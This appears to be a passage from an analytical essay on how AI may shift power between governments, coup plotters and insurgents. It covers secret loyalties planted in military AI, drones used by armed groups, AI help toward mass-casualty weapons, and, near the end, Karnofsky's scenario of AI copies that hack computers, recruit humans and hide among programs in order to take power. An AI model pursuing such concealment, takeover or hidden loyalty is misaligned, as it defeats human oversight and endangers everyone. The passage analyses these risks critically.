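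Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state replaces officers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone who helps to build a military AI gives it a secret loyalty, which nobody notices until he uses it.
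- A small group gets exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Coup plotters have traditionally had to win over many officers, any of whom might betray them, but with AI they might need almost nobody's help. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, having outsiders test them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the best systems among several institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether an AI in charge of dangerous weapons could leave any room for human disobedience.

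Many rebellions succeed when the army stops fighting, as the Iranian army did in 1979 and the Afghan army did in 2021. An army of robots would not desert or change sides. Rebels would have to hack it or win over the few people who controlled it, so a coup might become a more realistic way to overthrow a government than a guerrilla war. No state has such an army, so this argument is based on past cases in which human soldiers refused to fight and on a guess about how completely machines could replace them.

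### Drones and AI for the weaker side

AI may instead help insurgents more than governments. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay "Losing the War of the Future", Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI let small states and armed groups do more damage to stronger opponents. He expects every armed group to soon have access to AI tools for analysing intelligence and planning attacks, because private companies develop these tools and they spread quickly.

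There is good evidence that drones have helped non-state armed groups. JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). In September 2026, JNIM ambushed a Malian and Russian convoy, striking first with drones and then attacking on the ground. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) also finds that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage.

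However, JNIM already controlled much of the countryside before its first armed drone attack in 2023, so drones do not explain how it became strong. Both sides are gaining from the technology, since the governments JNIM fights have bought larger Turkish drones.

There is little evidence that insurgents gain much from AI itself. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, quotes Somalia's ambassador to the United Nations as saying in September 2026 that extremist groups use AI to plan attacks, but gives no example. Part of Scharre's own argument also suggests that AI favours governments. He thinks a country's total computing power will determine its strength in AI, much as factories determined military strength in the industrial age. A rebel group can run a small model on a laptop but lacks the computing power to analyse a whole country's phone traffic.

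Terrorists may need less from AI than armies do. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, points out that they often accept hitting the wrong people, so they could use crude autonomous weapons that a careful army would reject. Because terrorists usually attack unprotected civilians, the software would not have to cope with battlefield camouflage and jamming. He expects such attacks within a few years, though he also notes that al-Qaeda was years late in adopting social media. Fishman acknowledges a commercial interest because his company sells safety services to AI developers.

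### Help towards weapons of mass destruction

A greater danger is that AI might help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that one determined person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a month-long study for the British government, treats this as the worst case of AI strengthening non-state groups.

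The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why people worry about chemical and biological attacks by terrorists, and why such attacks have been rare. The cult had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it had hoped. AI could supply some of the knowledge that Aum lacked. A group would still have to obtain materials, work without attracting attention and deliver the weapon, and it is uncertain how much AI would help with those steps.

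A weapon of this kind would make a small group far more dangerous without enabling it to govern anyone. The group could perhaps coerce a government, although a group in hiding has trouble proving that it will keep its side of a bargain. Fear of such attacks would also give governments a strong reason to watch everyone more closely, which would hinder ordinary insurgents.

### Deception and grievances

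Insurgents learn how surveillance works and adapt to it. A former drone operator told The Intercept in 2014 that some Taliban leaders handed out SIM cards at random among their men to confuse American tracking. Osama bin Laden lived without a phone or an internet connection and sent messages by courier. But a leader who relies on couriers can barely direct anything, and the Americans eventually found bin Laden by following one of his.

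Collecting the right information is not enough if officials dismiss it. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for an attack like that of 7 October more than a year in advance, but officers decided that Hamas could not carry it out. AI might have assessed the plan better. But it would also have to assess many other plans that came to nothing, and Hamas could try to mislead software by behaving peacefully, as it misled people.

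Identifying insurgents also does not resolve their grievances. By the 1990s Britain had informers throughout the Provisional IRA, including a senior member of the unit that hunted informers. They probably prevented many attacks and helped persuade the IRA that it could not win. But the conflict ended through a political agreement in 1998 that gave the IRA's allies a share of power. If Britain had simply arrested everyone it had identified, people with the same grievances could have replaced them.

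Some insurgencies have ended without such a settlement. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers without giving Tamils the autonomy many wanted, and no comparable rebellion has followed. AI might make this outcome more common by letting a government arrest new members as fast as they joined. People would still have the grievance but could do little about it by force.

### An enemy without restraint

Insurgents have often benefited from limits on what their enemies were willing to do. An army willing to kill everyone in a region does not need to tell insurgents from civilians. In the 1750s China's Qing dynasty crushed a revolt by the Dzungars, a people of Central Asia, and set out to destroy them. Most of the population was killed, died of smallpox or fled, and the Dzungars never rebelled again.

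Brutality has failed when the stronger side had too few troops or needed the population alive. In Yugoslavia, German forces shot up to 100 hostages for each German soldier killed, but the partisans kept growing. The Germans were fighting several other wars at once and wanted the country's metals and labour.

Advanced AI could weaken both limits. Robots could serve as troops, and they would not refuse to take part in a massacre unless they were designed to. A state whose machines did most of its work would also lose less by killing or expelling the people of a rebellious province. Its leaders' consciences and the reactions of other countries might be the only restraints left. Historical evidence suggests that the two limits have mattered, but nobody knows whether AI will remove them.

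Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, considers an enemy that no human controls in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes only that AI systems become about as capable as people, not superintelligent, and share the aim of taking power. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies could earn money, break into other computers and pay or persuade people to help them, then build up their own equipment somewhere safe.

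At first these AI systems would be in much the same position as guerrillas. Because they would be weaker than the world's armies, they would avoid open battle, rely on human helpers and hide among millions of ordinary programs. Humans would face the identification problem when trying to tell them apart from those programs. Like Mao's rebels, the AI systems would fight openly only once they were strong enough.

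If an advanced AI won a war against humanity, people who resisted it would lack most of the advantages of past guerrillas. The AI could not withdraw as France did from Algeria, because its survival would be at stake. It would have no voters to grow tired of the war. Hiding among civilians would not help if it treated every human as a threat. Small groups might survive in forests and mountains without endangering anything the AI needed, and irregular war would continue there without changing the outcome.

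Karnofsky's essay is about whether such systems could win, not whether they would try. His figure for the number of copies depends on uncertain estimates of how much computing power training would take. The copies might disagree with one another, and people could use other AI systems to find and fight them. There is no historical case to test the argument against.

An uncontrolled AI would also depend on human workers, as human conquerors have, until robots could run power stations, mines and chip factories. These workers could refuse to work or sabotage the machines, so resistance would have its best chance before the AI could replace them.
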